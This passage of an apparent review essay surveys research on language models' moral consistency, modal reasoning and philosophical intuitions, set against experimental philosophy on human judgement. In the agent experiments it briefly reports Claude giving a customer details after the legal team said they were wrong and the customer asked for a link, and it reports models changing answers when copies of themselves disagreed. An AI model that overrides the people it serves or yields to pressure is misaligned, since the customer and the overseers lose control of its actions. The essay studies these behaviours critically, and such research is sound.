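So the models did not simply adopt whatever view they had heard last. But this doesn't show that they responded to the merits of the arguments, since a bad argument for a nearby position might have worked just as well. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit. Controlling for these ratings, and for length and emotional tone, changed the effect of distance by no more than 19%.

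Wang and Koch's other experiments give clearer evidence that pressure affects models' answers. In one, they made up a position and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. Models gave more weight to positions presented as their own earlier answers. In another, they showed a model responses from three copies of itself, each assigned an opinion. The more capable models kept their answers when a majority of the copies disagreed but changed them when all three did.

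A direct comparison would use three replies to the same verdict: a bare objection, a good argument against it, and a bad argument of equal length for the same conclusion. A competent judge should change its verdict in response to the good argument and mostly ignore the other two. Agreeing on which moral arguments are good would be hard, so it would make sense to begin with factual corrections and obvious fallacies.

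### Can the choices form a ranking?

If injuring a stranger is worse than betraying a friend, and betraying a friend is worse than defacing a temple, then injuring a stranger is worse than defacing a temple. This property of rankings is called transitivity. If a model accepts the first two judgements but says that defacing a temple is worse than injuring a stranger, no scale of wrongness fits all three answers.

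Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models on seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. Each model read 21 pairs of one-sentence descriptions of violations and had to say which violation in each pair was worse. The researchers did this at six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

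The model had to reply "1" or "2", so the researchers could read its preference from the probabilities it gave those two tokens, without collecting repeated answers. If "1" gets 0.7, the model favours the first description with probability 0.7. The researchers couldn't use this method on Claude, because its token probabilities aren't available, and they had to turn reasoning off.

They checked the probabilities against three standards:

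- In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted, in the sense that the model never favoured the lower-ranked violation as the worse one.
- In 8 sets, the model followed a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair.
- In 13 sets, the choices fitted a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew a ranking at random before each choice.

The last standard allows a model to have more than one defensible view. Write P(x,y) for the probability that it calls x worse than y. Every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. So P(x,z) must be at least as large as the probability that the first two both hold, which is at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1. This gives

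P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

Suppose a model always calls the injury worse than the betrayal and the betrayal worse than the damage to the temple, but calls the injury worse than the damage to the temple only half the time. The left side is then 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so no mixture of rankings could produce its choices. With seven principles, further conditions of this kind apply.

The models' choices formed a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets, whereas deciding all 21 pairs by coin toss would produce one only about 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹). GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. More damagingly, reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok put physical harm at the top in one order and second from the bottom in the other. Order bias could even help a model pass, since a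 model that always chose the first description would produce a perfect ranking if the pairs followed a fixed list.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Wasson and colleagues consider this an illusion created by averaging, because the individual sets don't show it. But averaging over both orders also cancels a bias towards a position, so the models may share a weak preference that the bias hides in the individual sets. Even if they do, the preference might not be about principles, since human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts at every level.

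### Four conditions for coherent judgement

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* adds conditions for models that act on their verdicts:

- **Stability:** rewording a case does not change the verdict.
- **Monotonicity:** as one consideration grows stronger, the verdict may switch but does not switch back.
- **Decisiveness:** the same prompt gets the same verdict nearly every time.
- **Pareto viability:** when everyone with a stake prefers one option and everyone in charge permits it, the model chooses it.

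Nine models played an agent in three situations: deciding whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval, whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether to answer a customer's question about data or send a link. Each situation had 25 versions, which combined five wordings with five levels of stakes, and each model responded to each version 100 times.

At one level of stakes, rewording alone made a 99-percentage-point difference in how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Doing well in one situation didn't predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 out of 1 overall on the leak and 0.21 on the question about data.

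The scores don't depend on which view a model takes. On the question about data, Claude nearly always gave the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instructions and held back 85–90% of the time, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80 respectively. Firmness has a drawback, though, because Claude kept giving the details after the legal team had told it that the details contained errors and the customer had asked for the link.

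The models also responded to morally relevant changes. Claude recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost very little and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. Monotonicity was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and situation. Given these results, the paper's conclusion that such agents may not yet be the kind of thing one can meaningfully align with human values seems too strong to draw from three situations. The paper leaves open whether the models have underlying policies that wording obscures or no policies at all. Huang's free-text results support the first possibility, at least for written dilemmas.

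### Do the reasons match the choices?

A model can also be inconsistent within a single answer. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* using Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which describes six stages of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment through obeying social rules to applying abstract principles. Thirteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, responded to six dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug that his dying wife needs. Other language models then assigned each response to a stage.

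The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, but only about 20% of people belong there. Only 10% of the responses were at stage 4, compared with about half of people. Asking a model to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that post-training has taught models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning.

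The high scores are poor evidence for that, because a model that reasoned from principles would get them too. The researchers admit that their interpretation may be circular, since the top stages resemble what post-training rewards and the models that scored the answers had similar training. As a partial check, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, which had less moral training and, they say, scored lower. But in their own results its average stage is 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B's 5.00, although it did use a sparser moral vocabulary.

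Kohlberg's stages also probably don't suit machines. They describe how people's reasoning changes as they grow up, but a model learns from the writing of children, lawyers and philosophers all at once, so there is no reason to expect it to reason from obedience before it reasons from principles. Comparing small models with large ones doesn't show how either developed. Models stayed at much the same stage across all six dilemmas, but this isn't suspicious in itself. Someone who argues from rights in both the drug and trolley dilemmas will stay at one stage even while paying close attention to each case.

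A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices would be more serious, for example if it argued that life matters more than property and then said that the man must let his wife die. Some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers associated with stages 3 and 4. But a stage describes a person's reasons, and a choice alone doesn't tell us what those are. A man might refuse to steal because he fears prison or because he thinks everyone has a right to their property. A better test would check whether the principle a model states, applied to the facts of the case, supports its choice.

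### Hard cases or noise?

Most of these experiments use dilemmas, and a defender of the models can reply that dilemmas are hard. People's moral verdicts also shift with wording and order. A thoughtful person who finds a case evenly balanced might lean different ways on different days, and Wasson and colleagues agree that such variation isn't irrational in itself.

But someone who is 60% confident that an act is permissible should be about 60% confident however the question is worded. Suppose we give each of two models the same case 100 times in each of five wordings. The table shows how often each model's answer is that the act is permissible.

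| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58% | 63% | 60% | 57% | 62% | 60% |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Chance alone would make each figure vary by about 5 percentage points, since √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.05. Model A's answers are consistent with steady uncertainty, while model B's depend on the wording. A tester who used only one wording would think B was certain, and one who looked only at the averages couldn't tell the models apart. The stability score in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* makes this comparison by subtracting the variation expected from chance. Model A still has a practical fault if it tells each user "yes" or "no" without mentioning its uncertainty.

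The difficulty of a case does explain some flips. Huang models a yes-or-no answer with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is how strongly the model favours the action, m is the push from the wording and s is how gradually its answers change. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. If the case is evenly balanced, so that θ = 0, changing the wording moves p from 12% to 88%. If θ = 0.8, the same push moves it by less than one point. A large flip on a close case can therefore come from a small bias, and a model that never flips on clear cases may have the same bias.

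A good test should therefore include both kinds of case. Oh and Demberg added choices between killing people and sparing them, and report that models were highly accurate on these across different formats. This suggests that the models understood the task but had trouble weighing one consideration against another. Difficulty doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly everything, however, because a judge who is unsure has no reason to prefer one word over another.

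If a model's uncertainty is reasonable, its answers should also change when morally relevant facts change. A model that is uncertain about the surgeon should be more likely to permit the operation if the young man volunteers, however the question is worded and whichever option comes first.

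## Can models tell the possible from the impossible?

When people say that a model is good or bad at "modal reasoning", they may mean any of three abilities:

- drawing valid inferences with words such as "must" and "might". If the keys must be either upstairs or downstairs, it doesn't follow that they must be upstairs or that they must be downstairs, because you may not know which;
- telling unlikely events from impossible ones. Staying awake for five days is unlikely, but staying awake for five years is impossible;
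- judging what is metaphysically possible, as the question about water and hydrogen requires.

A person or program can have one of these abilities and lack another. A simple logic program can handle "must" perfectly but contain no information about sleep, and a doctor who knows a great deal about sleep may have no idea whether water could have lacked hydrogen.

### Inferences with "must" and "might"

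Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models whether one statement follows from others. Logicians usually explain "must" and "might" in terms of possible worlds. "It must be raining" means that it is raining in every world compatible with what the speaker knows, and "it might be raining" means that it is raining in at least one. For each pattern of inference, the researchers wrote 20 ordinary examples and 20 with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that the models couldn't rely on knowledge of the world.

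Guessing would score 50% on patterns whose validity nobody disputes. Llama 3.1 405B did best with 89.5%, and Mistral 7B scored 49%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3 Opus from 74% to 90%. These models are all old now, so their mistakes are more instructive than their scores. Nearly all the models, including the best, accepted the bad inference about the keys. They also accepted that if the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, the keys might be in both places at once.

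Some of the models' answers contradicted each other. Suppose you know that a dog, Fido, is either inside or in the garden, but you don't know which. Many models, including versions of GPT-4, gave all three of these answers:

1. "Fido might not be in the garden" implies "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden."
2. "Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden" and "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden" together imply "Fido is inside."
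3. "Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden" and "Fido might not be in the garden" do *not* together imply "Fido is inside."

By answer 1, the second premise in answer 3 implies that it's not the case that Fido must be in the garden. By answer 2, this and the first premise imply that Fido is inside. But according to answer 3, that conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, so at least one of the answers is wrong. We can tell this without settling whether the inference in answer 2 is valid, which some logicians dispute. It looks invalid, because you can accept both its premises while having no idea where Fido is.

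Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from a simpler inference: Fido is inside or in the garden; he isn't in the garden; so he is inside. The inference in answer 2 has the same form, with "must be in the garden" in place of "is in the garden". The inference in answer 3 doesn't, because it has "might not" instead of "not … must". A model that judged inferences by the form of their wording would accept the one in answer 2 and reject the one in answer 3. When the researchers asked leading models all three questions in a single conversation, the models still often gave inconsistent answers, and the order of the questions greatly affected the answers.

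The same tendency could explain a mistake about basketball. The Lakers, Warriors and Celtics are the only teams left in a tournament, with the Lakers far ahead and the Celtics far behind. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. The Warriors probably won't win. But it isn't likely that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will, because the Warriors would probably win instead. The models that did best on the other inferences all got this wrong when they answered without reasoning first.

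### Obligation, permission and common sense

"Must" and "may" can also express obligation and permission. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compared how five models from 2024 reason about these with how they reason about what is certain or possible. GPT-4o accepted only 57% of inferences from an obligation to a permission, such as from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". Yet it accepted every inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The two patterns are logically equivalent, because if whatever is obligatory is permitted, then whatever isn't permitted isn't obligatory.

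The wording accounts for some of these failures. GPT-4o wrote that "can choose to" makes looking after your health sound optional, which is a sensible reading of the English. But "can choose to" is one of five ways to express permission that Ozeki and colleagues list. If they used all five about equally often, it would appear in about 12 of the 60 questions, so it could explain at most about 12 of GPT-4o's 26 wrong answers.

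Negation caused trouble in longer arguments. GPT-4o mini was right every time when it only had to apply a rule, as in "All teachers must be qualified; she is a teacher; so she must be qualified." It was right only 45% of the time when it had to reason backwards, from the fact that she need not be qualified to the conclusion that she isn't a teacher. But negation can't be the whole problem, since GPT-4o handled "not permitted, so not obligatory" perfectly.

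Models were also influenced by whether the content of an inference was sensible, which doesn't affect its validity. For example, "you are not permitted to litter" implies "you are obligated not to litter." GPT-4o accepted every inference of this form when the content agreed with common sense, but only 45% when it conflicted. Across all the patterns of obligation and permission, it scored 94% on sensible content, 87% on nonsense words and 72% on content that contradicted common sense. People show a similar bias. Phi-4, a smaller model, did best on content that contradicted common sense.

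Giving GPT-4o one solved example of each pattern raised its overall score on these inferences from 84% to 97%. The examples may have brought out an ability it already had, but they also showed it the right answer for every pattern in the test. Ozeki and colleagues suspect that models may simply have matched the patterns.

Even in logic, the right answer is sometimes disputed. In standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie". Most people would reject this inference, and Ozeki and colleagues marked "no" as the right answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) measures whether a model's answers lean towards formal logic or everyday judgement when the two conflict.

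### Newer models

Different kinds of necessity also follow different rules. Whatever is metaphysically necessary is true, but what ought to happen doesn't always happen. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, gave five recent models pairs of problems with the same premises and proposed conclusion but different stated rules, so the conclusion followed in only one of them. When the models answered directly, four of the five did worse than a baseline that used only the stated rules. But turning on reasoning mode raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 4.4% to 88.1% on the same prompts.

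A model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can work through the problem, so the failures from 2024 don't establish a fixed limit. Models' answers also depend heavily on how fully the question is stated. When Andrieu and Sileo left out the rules, the models often agreed with one another, but their answers best fitted different familiar logics. Users who ask whether something "must" be true rarely say which kind of necessity they mean.

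Models may still have trouble with inferences about probability. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests reasoning with the word "probably", and its results conflict with an earlier claim that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability.

### Unlikely or impossible?

A model can reason well with the word "might" without knowing which events are possible. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of short descriptions that differ only in how they end. Some describe ordinary events, some unusual ones, some events that break a law of nature, and some hardly make sense. 149 people sorted the descriptions into these categories, and another 50 rated how likely each event was. The table gives the results for all the descriptions, with one set as an example.

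| Category | Example: "chilling a drink using …" | Answers that matched the researchers' category | Average likelihood rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People could usually tell the impossible from the inconceivable, but they rated both as almost equally unlikely. So they probably weren't sorting the descriptions by likelihood alone.

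The researchers then measured how strongly language models expected each ending. If P(c|p) is the probability that a model gives to the ending c after the opening words p, its *surprisal* is

S = −log P(c|p)

so a less expected ending has a higher surprisal. For endings of several tokens, they averaged over the tokens. In all five GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. A program that only counted word sequences in a huge body of text did not separate these four categories, so the language models had learned more than which words often occur together. But their surprisal also varied widely among impossible events, nearly all of which people rated close to zero.

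Surprisal measures what people write rather than what can happen. As Hu and colleagues point out, the word "dragon" is very likely after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", though dragons don't exist. Matching people's judgements is also an imperfect test, because a model can agree with most people and still be wrong. Most people would say that chilling a drink using fire is impossible, but it is arguably possible, since a gas-powered camping fridge uses a flame to keep drinks cold.

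Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made the test harder by using impossible endings that fit the topic. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" is possible and "The cure for the disease was discovered by the medication" is not, but "medication" is more closely related to diseases. On pairs like this, every model they tested did no better than chance, many did worse, and larger models did not do better. These were base models, and nobody asked them whether medication can discover anything. A chatbot might answer that question correctly even if its underlying predictions favoured the wrong word.

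Information about possibility may also be present inside a model without showing up in its predictions. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for it in models with up to 13 billion weights. As a model processes a sentence, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers took the list at the final full stop of a probable sentence and subtracted the list for a matching impossible one. They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a direction, v, that runs from impossible to probable. Given a new pair with lists x₁ and x₂, they classified the first sentence as the probable one if

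x₁ · v > x₂ · v

that is, if the first list lies further along the direction. They found directions for the other pairs of categories in the same way. In models with at least two billion weights, this method matched or beat sentence probabilities at sorting new examples. It also succeeded on misleading pairs like the one about the cure, where probabilities pointed the wrong way.

Lepori and colleagues then used a sentence's position along three such directions to predict how many people would call the event possible. These are some of their results for Gemma 2 9B:

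| "Someone is about to …" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |

The internal directions give much better predictions here and better ones overall. However, the researchers fitted their prediction formula to people's answers, so the result shows that the model contains the information, not that it uses it when someone asks a question. They have some preliminary evidence that this information can affect what the model writes. When they pushed a model's internal state along one of these directions, its sentences tended to become stranger in the intended way.

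### Three views of metaphysical possibility

Most of the "impossible" events in these experiments break laws of nature, but they may still be metaphysically possible. Many philosophers would say that people could have stayed awake for five years if human biology had been different enough. Water without hydrogen, by contrast, is easy to picture as a clear liquid in a glass, but it is metaphysically impossible on Kripke's view.

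Stephen Yablo, in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), defends the traditional idea that we learn what is possible by conceiving of it. In his sense, a person finds a claim conceivable if she can imagine a world that she takes to make the claim true. A vivid picture isn't enough. We can imagine a mathematician announcing that she has found an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, but she might have made a mistake, so the scene doesn't make Goldbach's conjecture false. Conceiving of something gives us evidence that it is possible, but further facts can override that evidence. Someone who doesn't know what water is made of may find water without hydrogen conceivable, and learning chemistry can correct her.

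Yablo's account, though not about language models, gives some idea of what to expect from them. A model can write a story about almost anything, including the announcement about Goldbach's conjecture, so a coherent story from a model is very weak evidence that the events are possible. A competent model would also detect when its story fails to make the claim true. It should do fairly well where mistakes come from ignorance of science, since it was trained on so much science, and its mistakes should disappear when someone supplies the missing fact. Whether a model can imagine anything at all is a further question. Lepori and colleagues found that the direction separating impossible from inconceivable sentences tracks how easily people can picture them, and they connect this with Yablo's work. But the glass of water example shows that being easy to picture is not the same as being conceivable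 in Yablo's sense.

Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), starts from the everyday ability to judge what would have happened. Someone sees a rock roll down a hill into a bush and judges that if the bush hadn't been there, the rock would have ended up in the lake. She supposes the bush away and works out the rest in imagination, relying on what she knows about rocks and hills. Williamson, who also uses this account to question the notion of a priori knowledge, argues that anyone who can do this already has what she needs to judge necessity. In symbols,

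□A ↔ (¬A □→ ⊥)

or in words, A is necessary if and only if a contradiction would have followed had A been false. Suppose that water had lacked hydrogen. If we hold fixed that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, it would both contain hydrogen and lack it, which is a contradiction. So water necessarily contains hydrogen. The obvious objection is that we get this result only by holding water's composition fixed, and knowing that we should do so already looks like knowledge of what is necessary.

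If Williamson is right, nothing special about metaphysical questions puts them beyond a system trained on text. People often write about what would have happened, and a model that has learned to judge such claims well would have most of what it needs to answer metaphysical questions. Models that are better at everyday "what if" questions should then also be better at metaphysical ones, controlling for how much science they know.

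In *Modal Epistemology* (1998), Peter van Inwagen accepts that we know many ordinary possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left. But he doubts that anyone knows whether transparent iron is possible, or whether a person could exist without a material body. He compares judging what is possible to judging distances by eye, which works well across a field but not at all for the sun. To really imagine transparent iron, we would have to work out in detail how its atoms could let light through, and hardly anyone who claims to imagine it has done that.

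If he is right, the training text contains many confident claims about remote possibilities but no knowledge of them. Perhaps a machine could acquire an ability that people lack, but imitating our guesses is not a promising way to acquire it. A reliable model would answer that the table could have stood elsewhere but decline to judge whether a person could exist without a body. Agreement among models on the second question would be very weak evidence that their answer was correct.

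None of the experiments so far directly tests judgements of metaphysical possibility. The closest is *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), which finds a pattern inside a model that separates coherent from incoherent statements and predicts the model's classification before the model answers. The paper warns against calling this pattern a concept of impossibility. For such a model, "possible" may just mean compatible with the constraints it has learned from language.

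A small direct test would be easy to write. A tester could tell a model about an invented element, dorium, whose atoms have 130 protons and which jewellers first sold in Antwerp, then ask whether dorium could have had 131 protons and whether jewellers could have sold it first in Lima. On Kripke's view, the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. Dorium can't have been in the model's training data, but the data may have included enough about Kripke for the model to apply his view without any judgement of its own. As with any such test, the answer key could also be wrong if the theory behind it is wrong.

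### From logic and sleep to metaphysics

Skill at inference helps a model with the water question only after someone has supplied the right premises. Mistakes in inference are more informative, because a model that contradicts itself about Fido may well contradict itself about water too.

How much we can learn from a model's ability to spot impossible events depends on which account of modal knowledge is right. On Williamson's view, this ability is real but limited evidence that the model can judge metaphysical possibility, because both abilities draw on the same kind of imagination. On van Inwagen's view, it supports trusting the model only in ordinary cases, such as where the table could have stood. These cases matter most to users, who are more likely to ask whether a sofa could fit through a door than whether a person could exist without a body.

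The argument is weakest for remote possibilities. David Chalmers has argued that the mind is not physical because we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically just like us but with no consciousness. Two models might disagree about whether zombies are possible even if both made every inference correctly and gave the exact length of time a person can stay awake. We therefore couldn't use their scores on either kind of test to decide which to believe.

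## Do models judge philosophical thought experiments more reliably than people do?

People disagree about thought experiments too, so asking them may not settle a disagreement between two models about whether zombies are possible. Since about 2000, researchers in experimental philosophy have presented short stories like Thomson's and Gettier's to members of the public, and sometimes to professional philosophers, and compared their answers. The results give some idea of how well a model would have to do to improve on human judgment.

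### How steady are people's verdicts?

Much of this research is about free will. According to determinism, earlier events settle everything that happens, including every decision. Compatibilists think people could still act freely if determinism were true, and incompatibilists disagree. Nahmias and colleagues reported in 2006 that the public leans towards compatibilism. When they described a deterministic universe in which someone steals a necklace, people tended to say that the thief acted of her own free will.

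Nichols and Knobe complicated this a year later, as Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen explain in *Experimental Philosophy* (2026). People gave compatibilist answers about moral responsibility when they read a concrete description of what someone did, but incompatibilist answers when the description was abstract and theoretical. These answers are inconsistent, because if a thief in a deterministic universe is responsible for her theft, then responsibility is possible in a deterministic universe.

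The order in which people read the cases also affects their verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order influences professional philosophers no less than other people, even though most of the philosophers already knew the cases. Stich and Tobia, in *Intuition and Its Critics*, add that in some cases order substantially changed the philosophers' verdicts but not other people's. Whether an act is wrong doesn't depend on which story someone read first, so some of these verdicts must be mistaken.

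The evidence about culture is weaker. In 2001 Weinberg and colleagues reported that American students of East Asian background judged cases about knowledge differently from students of European background, but several later studies have challenged this. In 2004 Machery and colleagues found cultural differences in judgements about what words refer to, but two later studies with modified materials did not replicate them. Some reported differences between men and women have also failed to replicate. Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that two decades of data now favour stability. Stich and Machery reply that he understates the variation in the published results.

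Even a real order effect may be small compared with ordinary disagreement. Suppose 60% of people approve of an act when they read about it first and 50% when they read about it second. Order changed the verdict of at least one person in ten. But if the question has one correct answer, at least 45% of all the verdicts are wrong, and order doesn't explain most of those errors. Knobe argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that such splits come mainly from individuals who feel drawn both ways, and less from different people having different intuitions.

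### Are they answering the same question?

Sosa doubts that the surveys always reveal real disagreement. Two people who give different answers about whether Smith knows about the ten coins may mean different things by "know", or may have filled in the story differently, so both could be right. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, discuss similar disagreements that come purely from differences in meaning between languages. If the nearest Japanese word to "know" had a slightly different meaning, a model that always gave the same verdict in both languages would sometimes be wrong in one of them.

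Stich and Tobia have a good answer to part of this. What a person means by "know" doesn't change with the order of the cases or the font they are printed in, and researchers have reported effects of both. Sosa's reply therefore works best for differences between cultures, where the findings were least secure. If he said that reading one case first changes how people understand the next, the same would be true of philosophers, who also read cases in some order, and they would have trouble telling which question they had answered. Where two groups do have different concepts of knowledge, Stich and Tobia think a philosopher should say whose concept she is studying and why it is the better one.

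Sosa could also point out that a verdict swayed by the order of the cases doesn't come from understanding alone, so it isn't a rational intuition in his sense. Kirk Ludwig defends the method of cases in much the same way. But people hardly ever notice these influences, so we would have to run the experiments to find out which verdicts are intuitions.

### Do philosophers do better?

Another defence is that philosophers should trust the verdicts of philosophers. Machery and colleagues wrote that this idea "smacks of narcissism in the extreme". Horvath later pointed out that no chess grandmaster would doubt her own play because the public makes mistakes at chess, and asked why philosophers should be different.

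The best evidence against the defence is that philosophers do badly when tested. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's result is one example, and Stich and Tobia found no study in which philosophers were less susceptible to irrelevant influences than other people. Michael Devitt ran experiments to show that philosophers of language judge cases about reference more accurately, but he admits that the experiments failed to show this. Such results are to be expected, because people become experts by finding out when they are wrong. A chess player finds out when she loses, but a philosopher who misjudges the case of Smith's coins never finds out. Models lack this feedback too, since their developers have no answer key for such cases.

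*Philosophical Intuitions in the Free Will Debate* (Inarimori 2025) defends the narrower claim that philosophers are more reliable about free will, where many people misunderstand the question. Some miss that in a deterministic universe nobody could have done otherwise, given the same past. Others wrongly think determinism means our beliefs and desires make no difference to what we do. Inarimori ran a large survey with a new description of determinism, written to reduce these mistakes. Most participants who understood it gave compatibilist answers, at least about concrete immoral acts. But their judgements of responsibility were also closely linked to a desire to punish, so we can't assume that understanding alone produced them.

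This version of the defence is more convincing because a tester can check understanding against an answer key. A reader who thinks the thief might have walked away given exactly the same past has misread the story. But philosophers who understand determinism still disagree about free will, so good judgement must require more than understanding it.

### Predicting people

Whether a model could judge better than people depends on what a philosopher wants to know. If she wants to describe people's concept of causation, their answers are her data, and a model can at best predict them. But a model might in principle be a better judge of what causation itself is, because people's answers are only evidence about that.

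An experiment by Hitchcock and Knobe shows how a model can be good at predicting people's judgements without necessarily being a good judge. In the experiment's scenario, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire isn't, but one day both do. On average, people rated the statement that the red wire caused the short circuit at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. A model that predicts people well should therefore favour the red wire, but researchers disagree about whether a good judge would. Some think that people's disapproval distorts their judgement about causes, while others think that the ordinary concept of causation is partly about responsibility. If disapproval does distort people's judgement, a model that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat their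 mistake.

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight studies, including one about morality and causation, with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 to test how well the models predict people's answers. These models are now outdated. How closely they matched people varied from study to study, and GPT-4 was clearly the closest. But even when a model's answers correlated highly with people's, the model tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because its answers varied less.

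It is easy to see why less variation can exaggerate an effect. Researchers often measure the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation s, which measures how much individual answers vary:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

For the two wires, the difference between the averages is 4.9 − 2.7 = 2.2. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2, d would be 1.1. A model with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.5 would have a d of 4.4, because its ratings would greatly understate how much people disagree.

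Park and colleagues had already noticed something similar in an earlier OpenAI model. Across repeated runs, it gave almost the same answer every time to some subtle questions about politics and moral philosophy. They called this the "correct answer" effect. Almeida and colleagues tried to get more varied answers from GPT-4 by raising its "temperature", a setting that makes the choice of words more random, from the usual 1 to 1.2. A model's variation is hard to compare with people's because testers partly control it through this setting. Almeida and colleagues chose each model's temperature after a few trials, and they say the settings don't seem to be equivalent across models.

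Perhaps models would vary more if they played particular people. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) tried this in *Can Machines Philosophize?* They took an existing survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science and, for each participant, told GPT-3.5 to answer as a person with the same background. The participants had rated 30 statements from 0 to 100, such as "Electrons exist" and "Physicists discover imperceptible objects." Many of the statements favour scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it is, including the parts we can't see. Others favour instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction.

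The average ratings of the simulated physicists and philosophers differed from those of their real counterparts by only a few percent. The simulated group was slightly less realist, and its views were more coherent. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest that such simulations could replace human participants in some research.

The coherence is less impressive for the philosophers, because their prompts included the position each had chosen. A program told to answer as an instrumentalist only has to say what instrumentalists say, while a real instrumentalist may have doubts about electrons. The physicists' prompts gave only facts such as their field and years of research. Two real physicists with the same background can disagree about electrons, but their simulated versions got identical prompts and could differ only by chance. If the aim is to predict what these people think, extra coherence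 is an error. It isn't clearly a virtue in a judge either, since someone who denied the existence of everything too small to see would also be coherent.

### Could a model be a better judge?

*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions*, a paper Inarimori co-wrote, considers using models' verdicts without expecting them to match people's. It suggests that models might do better because people misunderstand thought experiments and are swayed by irrelevant details, while models may soon avoid both problems.

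The paper tests this on free will and determinism. The models understood the cases better than the human participants did, especially the deterministic ones, but framing and question order still strongly affected their answers. The paper concludes that models are not yet reliable sources of philosophical intuitions and need substantial technical improvement.

This is an advantage over people, since a verdict about determinism is worth little if the judge has misunderstood determinism. But the models were still highly sensitive to framing and order, so poor understanding may not fully explain why people are easily swayed. Order also influenced the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, even though they knew the trolley cases well. The result doesn't show that models are more easily swayed than people, though the models' bias towards "no" in moral dilemmas, which people didn't share,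 suggests that they sometimes are.

Researchers also have to be careful about what they count as misunderstanding. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a 2025 post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, objects to adjusting the materials until people's answers look more respectable to philosophers. If researchers treated every surprising answer as a misunderstanding, a model trained on a lot of philosophy would score better than the public just by giving the answers philosophers expect.

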